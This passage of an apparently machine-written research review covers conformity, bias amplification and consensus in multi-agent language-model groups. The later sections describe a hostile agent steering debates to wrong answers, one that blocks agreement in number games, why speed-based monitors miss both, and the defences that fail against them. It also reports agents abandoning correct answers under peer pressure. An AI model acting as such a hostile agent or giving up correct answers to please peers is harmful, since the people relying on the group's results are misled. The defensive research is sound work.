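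A larger experiment on group size shows how chance gives way to bias. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had agents meet in pairs, each naming one of two words and scoring points if the words matched. The agents remembered their last five meetings. For most runs, the researchers replaced live model calls with answer probabilities that they had extracted from the models beforehand, which let them simulate very large groups. These are the results for GPT-4o with the words "White" and "African":

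| Agents | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs ending in "African" | 60% | 72% | 98% | 100% |

GPT-4o had no clear preference between the two words before the agents interacted, so the interaction created the bias. Adding agents made the outcome more predictable but no more balanced, and it did not slow agreement much. Small groups agreed within a few rounds and could settle on either word. In mid-sized groups, the typical time to reach agreement grew only with the logarithm of the group's size.

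### Mixing models and temperatures

Groups of different agents might amplify a shared lean less than groups of identical ones. Okawa compared groups of three copies of GPT-4.1, Llama-405B or DeepSeek-V3 with groups that mixed these models, all at temperature 1.2. As Okawa varied the added bias, the final m ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the uniform groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones. The equation closely predicted the mixed groups' results using values of J and h estimated only from the uniform groups.

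Mixing agents can stop the amplification because, near an even split, each round multiplies m by the average of the agents' J/T. If half the agents have a J/T of 1.25 and the other half ignore their peers (a J/T of 0), the average is 0.625, which is below 1, so the amplification stops. A group in which every agent ignored its peers would be even safer. The narrower range in mixed groups is roughly what averaging three models would produce, and it doesn't show that a mixture beats the least conformist of its members. Mixing models differs from Zhu and colleagues' remedy of selecting diverse first answers, which works with copies of one model.

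Okawa also mixed sampling temperatures within a group, and reports less bias and better performance on both the portfolios and the judging. The model probably doesn't explain this result. The agents building portfolios had temperatures of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, and their average 1/T is only 0.3% higher than in a group where every agent has 1.5. The judges' temperatures ran from 1.3 to 1.7, which raises the average by 0.9%. According to the equation, differences this small should have almost no effect, and any effect should slightly strengthen the amplification near an even split. The mixed groups also had six advisers and ten judges, whereas the original groups had ten advisers and six judges. If the uniform groups in this comparison kept their original sizes, part of the improvement may come from group size.

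### Network connections and the speed of agreement

In Okawa's full version of the model, J is how strongly an agent conforms to one peer, multiplied by the number of peers it can see. Agents that see fewer peers should therefore settle less firmly, as they did in the letter task.

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, measured how the connections between agents affect how quickly they agree. Each of 20 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, started out for, against or neutral on a subject such as bitcoin, veganism or remote work. In each of 80 rounds, every agent read its neighbours' messages and wrote a new one, and a separate model scored each message on a scale from against to for.

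The researchers compared the results with the DeGroot model, a classic account of human opinion in which each person repeatedly averages the views of the people they listen to. It makes one prediction about speed and another about where the group ends up. Disagreement should shrink by a constant factor per round, which means that it halves every

ln 2 / (−ln λ)

rounds. Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, calculated from the table of who listens to whom and how much. Roughly, it is the fraction of the disagreement that survives each round.

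Suppose each of 20 agents gives its own previous view a weight of 80% and divides the rest equally among the agents it reads. If every agent reads all the others, λ is 0.79 and disagreement halves in about three rounds. If the agents form a ring and each reads only the two next to it, λ is 0.99 and disagreement takes about 70 rounds to halve.

Opinions on bitcoin were scored from 0 to 1, and their standard deviation fell exponentially from about 0.4 to about 0.1. Better-connected groups converged faster, and the measured halving times were close to those the formula predicted.

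The DeGroot model predicts that a group will end at a weighted average of its members' starting opinions. When Yazici and colleagues used that average to predict whether agents would end up for, neutral or against, it was right 32% of the time, about as often as a random guess. Groups that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could still turn against it, while groups that began against it tended to stay there. Groups discussing veganism drifted towards favouring it. The researchers suspect that pretraining and later alignment training put these preferences into the model, but they did not test this.

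So the agents agreed sooner when they had more connections, but what they agreed on depended largely on the model's own preference. Adding links to such a group would speed up agreement without increasing the influence of the members' starting views on the outcome.

The prompts may explain some of the close match on speed, because they told each agent in numbers how much weight to give its own view. Without these numbers, the final disagreement was about twice as large (0.165 compared with 0.083). Agents with a shared preference could also converge without any contact, by drifting towards the same position. The effect of connectivity is therefore better evidence that agents influence each other than the exponential fall in disagreement.

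### How much is bias and how much is influence

Okawa's own estimates raise the same question. On the Jane and John task, the fitted conformity of the GPT models was below zero, yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano still became one-sided at low temperature. The equation can produce this without any influence between agents. With J = 0, h = 0.05 and T = 0.05, m is 0.76 in the first round, so 88% of agents choose A. Low noise makes each copy follow its own bias more consistently, and the resulting agreement looks like conformity.

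De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, separates the two by looking at individual updates. The agents sit on a square grid, each holding the answer "yes" or "no". One at a time, they see the answers of their four nearest neighbours and choose again. If k is the number of neighbours giving the favoured answer minus the number giving the other, the log-odds that the agent gives the favoured answer are

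2(h + J·k)

where h and J now already include the division by temperature. Counting the choices at each value of k gives an estimate of both, without access to the model's internals.

In all three small models tested, bias (h) was much larger than influence (J). Phi4-mini showed almost no influence at any temperature. Llama-3.1-8B showed the most, but at the lowest temperature its bias was still about eight times its influence, with h about 2.8 and J about 0.35. With those values, an agent gives the answer its bias favours 99.6% of the time when its neighbours are evenly divided, and 94% of the time when all four neighbours give the other answer.

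The ratio of 8 compares the bias with the pull of a single neighbour. Four neighbours who agree pull four times as hard, so the bias is only twice as strong as their combined pull. Language models also tend to prefer "yes" to "no" whatever the context, so a different pair of labels could give a very different ratio. De Nobili also found that changing the prompt could alter the balance greatly.

De Nobili argues that when bias dominates, agreement among many agents is no stronger evidence than one agent's answer. That is right if they all follow the same preference. He also argues that agreement is meaningful evidence when influence dominates, but agents that copy one another add no independent evidence either, as Batra and colleagues' calculation of effective voters showed. The grid experiment had no right answers, so it can't show whether agreement reached through influence is any more reliable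 than agreement produced by a shared bias.

### A thousand agents with nothing to decide

One way to measure influence on its own is to try to remove the bias. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia did this in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in Science Advances in 2026). Their agents chose between two meaningless letters, k and z, which the software randomly swapped during the run so that any preference for a letter would cancel out. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the other agents' current choices and picked a letter. It had no memory, did not see its own previous choice, and was not rewarded for agreeing or told to agree.

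The agents followed the majority anyway. In groups of 50, with each agent choosing ten times on average, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For nine of the ten models, the chance of choosing the first option fitted the magnetism equation with h = 0. At a given group size, a single number was enough to describe each model: β, which corresponds to J/T and measures how strongly its agents follow the majority.

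Any β above 1 produces a majority, but unanimity requires more, and the amount depends on the size of the group. When everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about e to the power −2β. In a group of N agents, the expected number of such strays is N times that. It falls to one when

β = ½ ln N

which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above this value, the time to unanimity grows only with the logarithm of N. Below it, the time grows exponentially, and a large group will in practice never become unanimous.

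In most models, β also fell as the list of peers grew longer, so each of these models had a group size beyond which its agents stopped agreeing. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents. The timing results for the largest groups come from few runs. GPT-4 Turbo had three runs with 500 agents and one with 1,000.

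The fall in β conflicts with Okawa's assumption that conformity grows in proportion to the number of visible peers. That assumption may still be reasonable for groups of three to eleven, but it would badly overstate conformity in a group of several hundred.

De Marzo told Dolan (2026, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*) that the set-up had "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". Following the majority is a sensible way to choose when nothing distinguishes the options, so the result alone does not show that agents would abandon a correct answer. Dolan also reports a follow-up that comes closer to showing this. Models that made no mistakes comparing line lengths when alone began to give wrong answers after reading that a group had chosen the wrong line. They did so more often when the prompt described the group's members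 as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots.

### Groups that settle against their own bias

When agents are both biased and conformist, their starting split can decide which option the group settles on. In the worked example at T = 0.5, a group that starts evenly split moves towards A. If m starts below about −0.1, meaning fewer than about 45% of the agents choose A, conformity outweighs the bias and the group settles on B.

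De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, looked for this in nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. The procedure resembled the letter experiment, but the options had meanings, so the researchers estimated a bias as well as β for each model and pair. One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of 50 Gemma-3-27B agents that started evenly split always moved towards the first. When 30% of the agents started with the first, some runs moved towards it and others towards the second. When only 10% did, virtually every run ended with the second. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the groups chose renewable energy from any starting point.

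If the bias is written as a fraction of the pull that a unanimous group exerts, the largest bias that conformity can hold in check is

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh √(1 − 1/β)

for β above 1. It is 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 3, so more conformist agents can get stuck further from their own preference. In simulations that began with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, this boundary separated the groups that stayed there from those that returned. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell on the side where a group can get stuck for Gemma-3-27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model, and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini.

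These results also limit how far De Nobili's ratio applies. A group can get stuck only if a unanimous majority influences an agent more than the bias does, as was the case for most of Gemma's opinion pairs. Whether bias or peer influence is stronger therefore depends on the model, the wording and the number of visible peers.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the option it would not have chosen if it had started evenly split. The pairs of options they tested include pizza and pasta, so the term does not always mean that something has gone wrong. In models that offer extended reasoning, they turned it off or set it to the minimum. How such groups behave when agents reason at length before answering is an open question, which matters because current models often work that way.

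Flint and colleagues found that groups can reverse the bias of their individual agents. Llama agents with an empty memory preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". A fixed bias cannot explain this, because in the magnetism model a group that starts evenly split leans towards h on average. The reversal suggests that an agent's preference changes with what it remembers of earlier meetings, so testing an agent alone can give the wrong direction for the group's bias as well as the wrong size.

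### Two options and a temperature setting

All of these equations describe a choice between two answers, or a few at most. They fit Okawa's judges, who had to pick one of two texts, but they describe the advisers only by analogy, because a portfolio divides money among many possible assets. The models of magnetism also don't include the effect of a good argument, and agents in the letter experiments saw only choices, without reasons.

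Using the sampling temperature as the noise in the equation is the more serious problem. If they were the same, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 would cut β to a fifth. GPT-4 Turbo's times to agreement matched a β of 3.75 at a temperature of 0.2, so at 1.0 β should have dropped to 0.75 and the majority should have disappeared. Yet when De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tried temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, majority-following hardly changed. In their follow-up with opinion pairs, they found no significant difference between 0.1 and 0.5. A higher temperature also had little effect on the final agreement among Bertalanič and Fortuna's ten debating agents.

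Much of the randomness in these experiments probably came from the prompts. Every query listed the agents under new random names, so the same split of opinion produced many different prompts. The model may have almost always given the same answer to any one prompt but different answers to different prompts, and temperature has little effect on that kind of variation.

Okawa's finding that low temperature locks in a bias may therefore hold only for some models and prompts. Even on De Nobili's grid, where temperature did matter, agreement did not break down at the same temperature for every model. Phi4-mini's bias had almost vanished at a temperature of 0.3, while Mistral-7B still reached near-complete agreement at 3.2.

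## One hostile agent in the group

A hostile agent argues for one chosen wrong answer in every round and never changes its position. Agents that give way to it all move to that answer, which can change the result of a majority vote. A strict critic can do accidental harm, because it objects to good answers as well as bad ones. But it promotes no answer of its own, so the agents it persuades to drop a good answer may scatter over several wrong ones.

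### Two measures of influence

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, in which two ordinary agents and one hostile agent debated for three rounds on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. They measured both the change in the majority vote's accuracy between the first and last rounds and the change in the share of ordinary agents giving the hostile agent's answer.

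Accuracy and agreement with the hostile agent need to be considered together, because accuracy can fall when agents become confused and pick various wrong answers, and agreement can rise when agents that were already wrong switch to the hostile agent's answer. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, on two of the four question sets.

| | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: agreement | Law: accuracy | Law: agreement |
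|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −29.6 | +27.5 | −22.2 | +35.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −25.4 | +39.1 | −14.4 | +41.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −23.2 | +20.0 | −9.4 | +29.9 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −8.6 | +9.8 | −10.6 | +23.3 |
| GPT-4o | −6.0 | −10.0 | +8.8 | −5.9 |

GPT-4o was the exception, as its agents moved away from the hostile agent's answer on all four question sets. Their accuracy on general knowledge fell anyway, so the hostile agent's answer can't account for that loss. With Llama on the law questions, agreement with the hostile agent rose three times as much as accuracy fell, probably because many of the agents that switched to its answer were already wrong.

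The hostile agent's own vote counted in this study, so it needed to win over only one of the two others to control the result. Adding ordinary agents, up to a group of six, raised accuracy, but it still fell by a similar proportion from round to round. Extending the debate to nine rounds did not help. Agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not switch back, so the recovery rate defined earlier was close to zero, and each further round was mainly another chance to lose correct answers. A prompt warning the agents about a possible adversary helped most, but not all, of the models.

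### Debate accuracy falls from 69% to 25%

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, put one hostile agent in a debate with three ordinary ones, all running Qwen3.5-9B. They used 400 questions from MMLU-Pro and ran each debate three times. Only the ordinary agents voted, so the hostile agent could affect the result only by changing their answers.

The accuracy of the ordinary agents' final answers fell from 68.9% to 25.4%. In at least 68% of the debates, most of the ordinary agents ended on the answer the hostile agent was arguing for. Accuracy also fell by 38 to 53 percentage points on four other question sets, including a drop from 84.0% to 33.7% on medical licensing questions.

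These figures are closer to a worst case than a typical one. When Ju and colleagues repeated the main test with hostile agents from earlier studies, accuracy stayed between 43% and 60%. The damage therefore depends heavily on how persuasive the hostile agent is.

### Meeting at one number

The second test used a game from Chen and colleagues in which agents try to converge on one number. The game has no right answer, so the test measures only agreement.

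Chen and colleagues did not tell the agents how to find a common number, and most agents moved to the average of everyone's current position. If three agents at 4, 10 and 16 all do this, they meet at 10 after one round. Some agents left themselves out of the average. If all n agents do that, each round multiplies the gap between any two by −1/(n − 1). The gap halves each round with three agents, but it never shrinks with two, because each moves to where the other was. This fits the finding that two easily swayed agents could swap numbers indefinitely, while ten of them often met.

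If the ordinary agents all moved to the full average, a hostile agent could not keep them apart. With the hostile agent at 2 and the other three at 4, 10 and 16, those three would all compute (4 + 10 + 16 + 2) / 4 = 8 and move there. A hostile agent can prevent agreement only if the ordinary agents react differently from one another to what they see, as language models often do. In the original game, two stubborn agents could each refuse to move toward the other, and a group of ten with several stubborn members split into clusters.

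In Ju and colleagues' version, the numbers ranged from 0 to 20, and the three ordinary agents had ten rounds to reach the same number. Their prompts made one agent stubborn, one suggestible and one neutral. The three agents agreed in 45.8% of games without a hostile agent and in 14.0% with one.

Giving the groups more time did not solve the problem. In a longer test, four ordinary agents were joined by a fifth that was either neutral or hostile. Within 50 rounds, 64% of the groups with a neutral fifth agent reached agreement, compared with 35% of those with a hostile one. The average game grew from 24.6 to 38.6 rounds, but these figures count every failed game as 50 rounds. With the failures removed from the published averages, successful games took about 11 rounds without a hostile agent and 17 with one. The hostile agent therefore delayed some agreements and prevented others.

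The effect also varied with the model and with who could read whom. Without a hostile agent, groups running Qwen2.5-32B and groups running Gemma-3-12B both reached agreement in about 95% of games. With one, the Qwen groups agreed in 21% of games and the Gemma groups in 75%. When the hostile agent could reach the others only through a stubborn agent at the centre of the network, agreement did not fall.

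In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) found the same kind of failure in a similar game. They added one to four hostile agents to eight ordinary ones running Qwen3-14B. Most failures came from running out of rounds, and the groups rarely settled on an invalid number. The stopping rule probably contributed to the timeouts. A game ended early only if two thirds of all agents voted to stop, so with four hostile agents in a group of twelve, every ordinary agent had to vote for it.

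They also found that in groups without any hostile agent, mentioning that one might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's rate of valid agreement from 75.4% to 59.1% and roughly doubled the time it took to agree.

### Why speed does not reveal a hostile agent

The hostile agent in the debates aimed to get the group to agree on a wrong answer, while the one in the number game aimed to prevent agreement. A monitor that checks only for unusually fast agreement, or only for deadlock, would miss one of these attacks.

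Deadlock is weak evidence in any case, because ordinary groups often fail to agree on their own. Suppose that one group in ten contains a hostile agent and that a number game ends without agreement. Using the ten-round figures from Ju and colleagues, the chance that this group contains a hostile agent is

(0.1 × 0.860) / (0.1 × 0.860 + 0.9 × 0.542) = 15%.

The failure raised suspicion only from 10% to 15%. The debates all ran for three rounds, so they don't directly measure how fast the agents agree. But they show that three rounds, which usually produce a majority for the right answer, can also produce a majority for the hostile agent's answer.

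### Filtering what agents read

Three of the defences that Ju and colleagues tested hide some messages from each ordinary agent. The fourth changes the agents themselves through training.

| | Debate accuracy, no hostile agent | Debate accuracy, hostile agent | Number game agreement, no hostile agent | Number game agreement, hostile agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68.9% | 25.4% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
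| Drop outliers | 68.4% | 46.1% | – | 23.3% |
| Hide less confident agents | 67.9% | 32.3% | 71.5% | 13.8% |
| Score and drop the worst | 68.3% | 36.8% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| Training | 71.3% | 68.8% | – | – |

The first filter comes from research on computer networks with faulty machines. Each agent sorts the numbers it receives and discards the highest and lowest before choosing its own. In a fully connected network, a procedure can guarantee agreement despite B hostile members only if the group has at least 3B + 1 members. A group of four with one hostile agent just meets this condition. But the guarantee applies to agents that follow a fixed rule for updating their numbers, and a language model may do something else with the numbers that remain.

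In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), fifteen ordinary agents running a small Llama model agreed almost every time when they used this filter, even with several hostile agents present. However, the hostile agents proposed numbers near the ends of the range, which the filter is designed to remove. The filter also raised agreement from 60% to 100% in a small test with no hostile agents, so part of its benefit comes from showing agents a narrower set of numbers.

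Exam answers have no highest or lowest value, so in debate each agent dropped the dissenting answer with the least support. This was the best of the three filters, but accuracy remained 23 points below normal. The filter favours whichever answer is gaining support, so once the hostile agent has persuaded another agent, that agent may drop the answer of a dissenter that is still right.

The second filter hides agents that are less confident than the agent reading them. It is based on a method from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which agents adopt the answers of more confident neighbours. A version that estimated confidence from a model's internal activity gave the right group answer every time, even when six of the seven agents were faulty. But each task had only ten questions, chosen so that strong models usually succeeded and weak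 ones usually failed.

A hostile agent can easily abuse a method that relies on agents to state their own confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested such a method with a hostile agent that always claimed full confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, average accuracy in fully connected groups fell from 69% to 14%. Ju and colleagues therefore calculated confidence from the probability that each model gave its own answer, but this was still the weakest defence in debate.

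The third filter, which Lee and colleagues proposed as a replacement, ignores what agents claim about themselves. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers and its own, then drops the lowest-scoring neighbours if their answers scored below its own. With this filter, accuracy stayed at 69% on the same commonsense questions. In groups of four GPT-5.6-sol agents and three hostile ones working on competition mathematics, the GPT-5.6-sol agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 93%, compared with 10% under the confidence method.

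The hostile agents in those tests gave answers from weaker models, which a strong agent can often recognise as wrong. A more persuasive opponent is harder to filter out, because an argument good enough to change an agent's answer will probably also earn a good score from a similar model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent with a wrong answer may score its correct neighbours low and discard them. In the number game, this filter nearly halved agreement even when all the agents were cooperating.

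### Training agents to keep their answers

For the training defence, Ju and colleagues collected points in debates where an ordinary agent had read the hostile agent's messages, and had the model write several replies at each point. They then looked at the answer the same agent had given at the same point in a debate on the same question without the hostile agent, and trained the model to prefer replies that matched this answer over replies that did not.

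Accuracy with the hostile agent present rose to 68.8%, almost exactly the normal level. The trained agents also scored 68.1% against the strongest earlier hostile agent, which had reduced untrained agents' accuracy to 42.8%. The study did not test the training in the number game. It also did not adapt the hostile agent to any of the defences, so an opponent prepared for the trained agents might do better.

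The training did not use the correct answers. An agent learned to keep the answer it would have given in a debate without a hostile agent, whether or not that answer was right. In those debates it may have accepted corrections from ordinary peers, so this is not quite the same as learning to be stubborn. But every training example contained a hostile agent, so the model could have learned to distrust all disagreement, not just bad arguments.

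### Deafness to valid criticism

Ju and colleagues did not test whether the trained agents still accepted valid corrections. Accuracy without a hostile agent rose slightly, from 68.9% to 71.3%, which rules out a general loss of ability. But Choi and colleagues found that agents which never communicate can vote about as accurately as agents that debate, so the trained agents could have scored well even if they ignored each other's corrections. A direct test would measure the recovery rate before and after training, on questions where an agent is wrong and a peer offers the right answer.

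In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on single models, with worrying results. They sent Llama-3.1-8B three messages in a row arguing against its answer. The messages were misleading if its initial answer was right, and gave the correct answer if it was wrong. The table shows the results on MMLU-Pro.

| Training | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers abandoned |
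|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| To resist misleading messages | 14.4% | 6.6% |
| To resist misleading messages and accept corrections | 89.4% | 73.5% |

The original model yielded to almost every challenge, so its high correction rate did not show good judgement. Training it only to resist made it reject most valid corrections too. Training it both to resist and to yield preserved most of the corrections but left it easy to mislead. The model trained both ways struck a much better balance on questions about safe behaviour, where it accepted 70.3% of corrections and abandoned only 14.0% of its correct answers.

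Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, both to resist wrong challenges and to accept right ones. In trivia dialogues where half the challenges were right and half were wrong, this balanced training raised the share of correct answers the model kept from 54.5% to 80.4%, and the share of corrections it accepted from 61.5% to 68.7%. When trained only to resist, the model accepted 13.7% of corrections and kept 50.7% of its correct answers, partly because some training runs produced models that refused to answer. Unlike the method of Ju and colleagues, the balanced training used the correct answers to decide when an agent should give way.

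## Strong and weak models in the same debate

An agent that never switches to another agent's answer keeps its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Whether switching is worth the risk depends on how often the other agents are right. In a group of unequal models, a weak agent that copies a strong one will usually improve. But the strong agent may also copy the weak one, and because more of its answers start out correct, it has more correct answers that could be replaced with wrong ones.

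How much this matters depends on the recovery rate r and the vulnerability rate v. An agent that is right on a share a of the questions becomes more accurate in a round of debate only if

r / v > a / (1 − a).

Debate makes an agent that is right half the time more accurate if its recovery rate r (how often it corrects a wrong answer) exceeds its vulnerability rate v (how often it abandons a right one). At 80% accuracy, r must be more than four times v, and at 90% more than nine times. Debate can therefore raise a weak model's accuracy and lower a strong model's, even when both have the same r and v.

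### Three models of unequal strength

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B together in groups of three. Alone, the models scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU. The agents answered, revised twice after reading each other's responses, and voted. The figures below give the accuracy of the vote before and after the debate, averaged over five runs of 100 questions.

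| Group | Commonsense questions | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
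| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |

Debate lowered accuracy on the commonsense questions in all ten groups but raised accuracy on school mathematics in six. Wynn and colleagues stress that debate can do harm even when strong models outnumber weak ones. In the groups with two GPT agents, the losses supporting this claim were about two points or less, and most of the averages have a standard error of one to three points.

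The groups with two Llama agents are better evidence. Replacing the third Llama with a Mistral roughly doubled the loss on all three tests, from about 4 points to 7 or 8. Laddha and colleagues also saw a larger loss with weaker partners. A Qwen3-4B scored 3.3 points lower after debating two smaller models than it did alone, whereas three copies of it debating each other lost less than a point.

Letting weak models vote often lowered accuracy more than letting them debate. With one agent of each kind, the first vote on MMLU was right 57.8% of the time, 25 points below GPT-4o-mini alone. The debate then raised accuracy by less than six points.

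In many groups, accuracy fell with each round, most clearly on MMLU and the commonsense questions. Across both rounds, agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Some agents that kept a correct answer in the first round abandoned it in the second.

### Agreeing peers and a reward for being right

Agents in these groups were more likely to drop a correct answer when fewer of the other two agents agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues read this as social influence. But an agent tends to be alone with the right answer on hard questions, where it might have changed its answer anyway. Their study had no control group that revised without reading peers' answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, which had such a control, revising without reading peers accounted for most of the changes.

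A better test keeps the questions the same and varies the number of peers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) did this with 23 models. One wrong peer reversed 11.2% of a model's correct MMLU answers, and four that agreed on the same wrong answer reversed 22.8%, so the number of peers does matter. The difficulty of the question matters too, since a single wrong peer reversed 36.5% of correct answers on harder, graduate-level science questions.

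An agent that changes its answer in a debate may be reacting to the text in its prompt more than deferring to another agent. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a wrong answer repeated in the prompt without any speaker moved models 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for one attributed to a named speaker.

Wynn and colleagues also tried giving agents an incentive to answer correctly. Their prompt set a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and told the agent to maximise its total. They took the idea from political surveys, where paying people for correct answers makes partisan answers less common. Harmful flips did not fall significantly, and in many cases they increased.

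A likely reason is that payment works on people who know the right answer but prefer to give another. If an agent has come to believe that its peers are right, it can maximise its payoff only by switching to their answer, and the prompt contained nothing to help it judge which answer was right. The payoff was also only described in the prompt and was not used to train the agent.

### What a stronger peer contributes

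Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, measured when a different model helps. They replaced one of three identical agents with another model, the peer, and compared the two remaining agents, the receivers, with agents in the original group. Two quantities predicted the receivers' gain after one exchange. One was the peer's advantage, meaning how much more accurate it was on the same questions. The other was reception, the share of cases in which a wrong receiver became right when the peer had started out right. Across nine pairings on mathematics, the fit was roughly

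gain = 0.6 + 1.09 × advantage × reception,

with gain and advantage in percentage points.

Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge that the formula fits partly because reception and gain come from the same answers. They therefore tested the formula on two new pairings. Qwen-7B gained 7.9 points from a peer with a 9.1-point advantage and 16.9 points from one with a 21.5-point advantage. Its reception was about 60% with both peers. Using the reception measured with the other peer, the formula predicted gains of 6.6 and 15.1 points, respectively.

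When the peer was weaker than the receivers, the average gain was only half a point. On mathematics, weak peers raised the vulnerability rate by less than a point. On questions that require combining several facts, a weaker Qwen-7B influenced its two Gemma partners far more, raising their recovery rate by 9.7 points and their vulnerability rate by 9.3, for a net gain of 1.2 points. Those figures imply that the Gemma models started out right about 45% of the time. If they had started at 80%, the same changes in the two rates would have lowered their accuracy by about 5.5 points.

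A stronger peer also does more harm when it is wrong. When Nilayam and colleagues had the peer defend a wrong answer, the receivers' vulnerability rate rose by 10.2 points if the peer was the stronger model and by 0.4 points if it was the weaker one.

In the five settings where the comparison was possible, the group's majority never beat the best accuracy of its most influential member, even though other members held correct answers that this member lacked. A fair baseline for a mixed debate is therefore its strongest member working alone. Speaking order affects how much that member contributes. In *When Order Matters*, a strong agent that spoke after two weak ones gained 0.9 points of influence for each extra point of advantage in accuracy.

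### Overturning a wrong majority

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. In one puzzle with exactly one spy, Rachel says she and Violet have the same role, and Violet says Rachel is telling the truth. Olivia says exactly one of them is telling the truth. If Rachel and Violet are both knights, Olivia is lying, so she is a knave or the spy. A statement by a fourth player, Peter, rules out Olivia as the spy, so she is a knave and he is the spy.

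Each agent first assigned a role to every player. The agents then discussed the players one at a time, revising their assignments, and voted on each role. A supervising model such as GPT-5 settled ties. The table gives the share of puzzles with every role correct.

| | 4 players | 6 players | 8 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group vote before debate | 17.3% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Group vote after debate | 69.3% | 46.7% | 36.0% |
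| Average agent before debate | 35.3% | 27.1% | 22.7% |
| Average agent after debate | 77.1% | 55.6% | 44.9% |

These gains are much larger than those in any ordinary comparison with a vote. The first vote was worse than the average agent, which happens when one strong agent solves many puzzles but two weaker ones outvote it. The standard team had a strong, a medium and a weak model, so much of the gain probably came from the strong agent's solutions spreading to the others. The player-by-player discussion also gave every agent more room to reason, and there was no control in which agents went through the players alone.

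In a regression predicting the final share of correct roles across 745 debates, initial accuracy had by far the largest coefficient. Larger teams also did better, but the extra member was always the strongest model, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of strength. Groups that began without a clear majority agreed less during the debate but ended more accurate. A second pass through the players made no significant difference.

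A second regression estimated how much each kind of change contributed to the final result. Agents rarely moved from a wrong majority to the right answer, but these moves had the largest positive weight, which grew with the size of the puzzle. The weight is per move, so these moves may not have produced most of the correct answers. It is large partly because leaving a wrong majority can change the vote, while staying with a correct majority does not.

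Strong models were far more likely to correct themselves when they belonged to a wrong majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of such cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one team, did so in only 3.6%. Wu, Li and Li conclude that the ability of the strongest member limits how well a team can do. A team of different strong models did slightly better than three copies of one strong model. Changing the order or length of the debate barely helped a team of weak models.

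### Two reasoning models that correct each other

A debate can sometimes do better than its strongest member would alone. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) paired Qwen3-32B with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Both models reason at length before answering. In one question, talent and effort both help students get into elite institutions, and the two are negatively correlated among those admitted. The models had to decide whether talent affects effort. The answer is no, because less talented students need more effort to get in, so selection alone creates the correlation.

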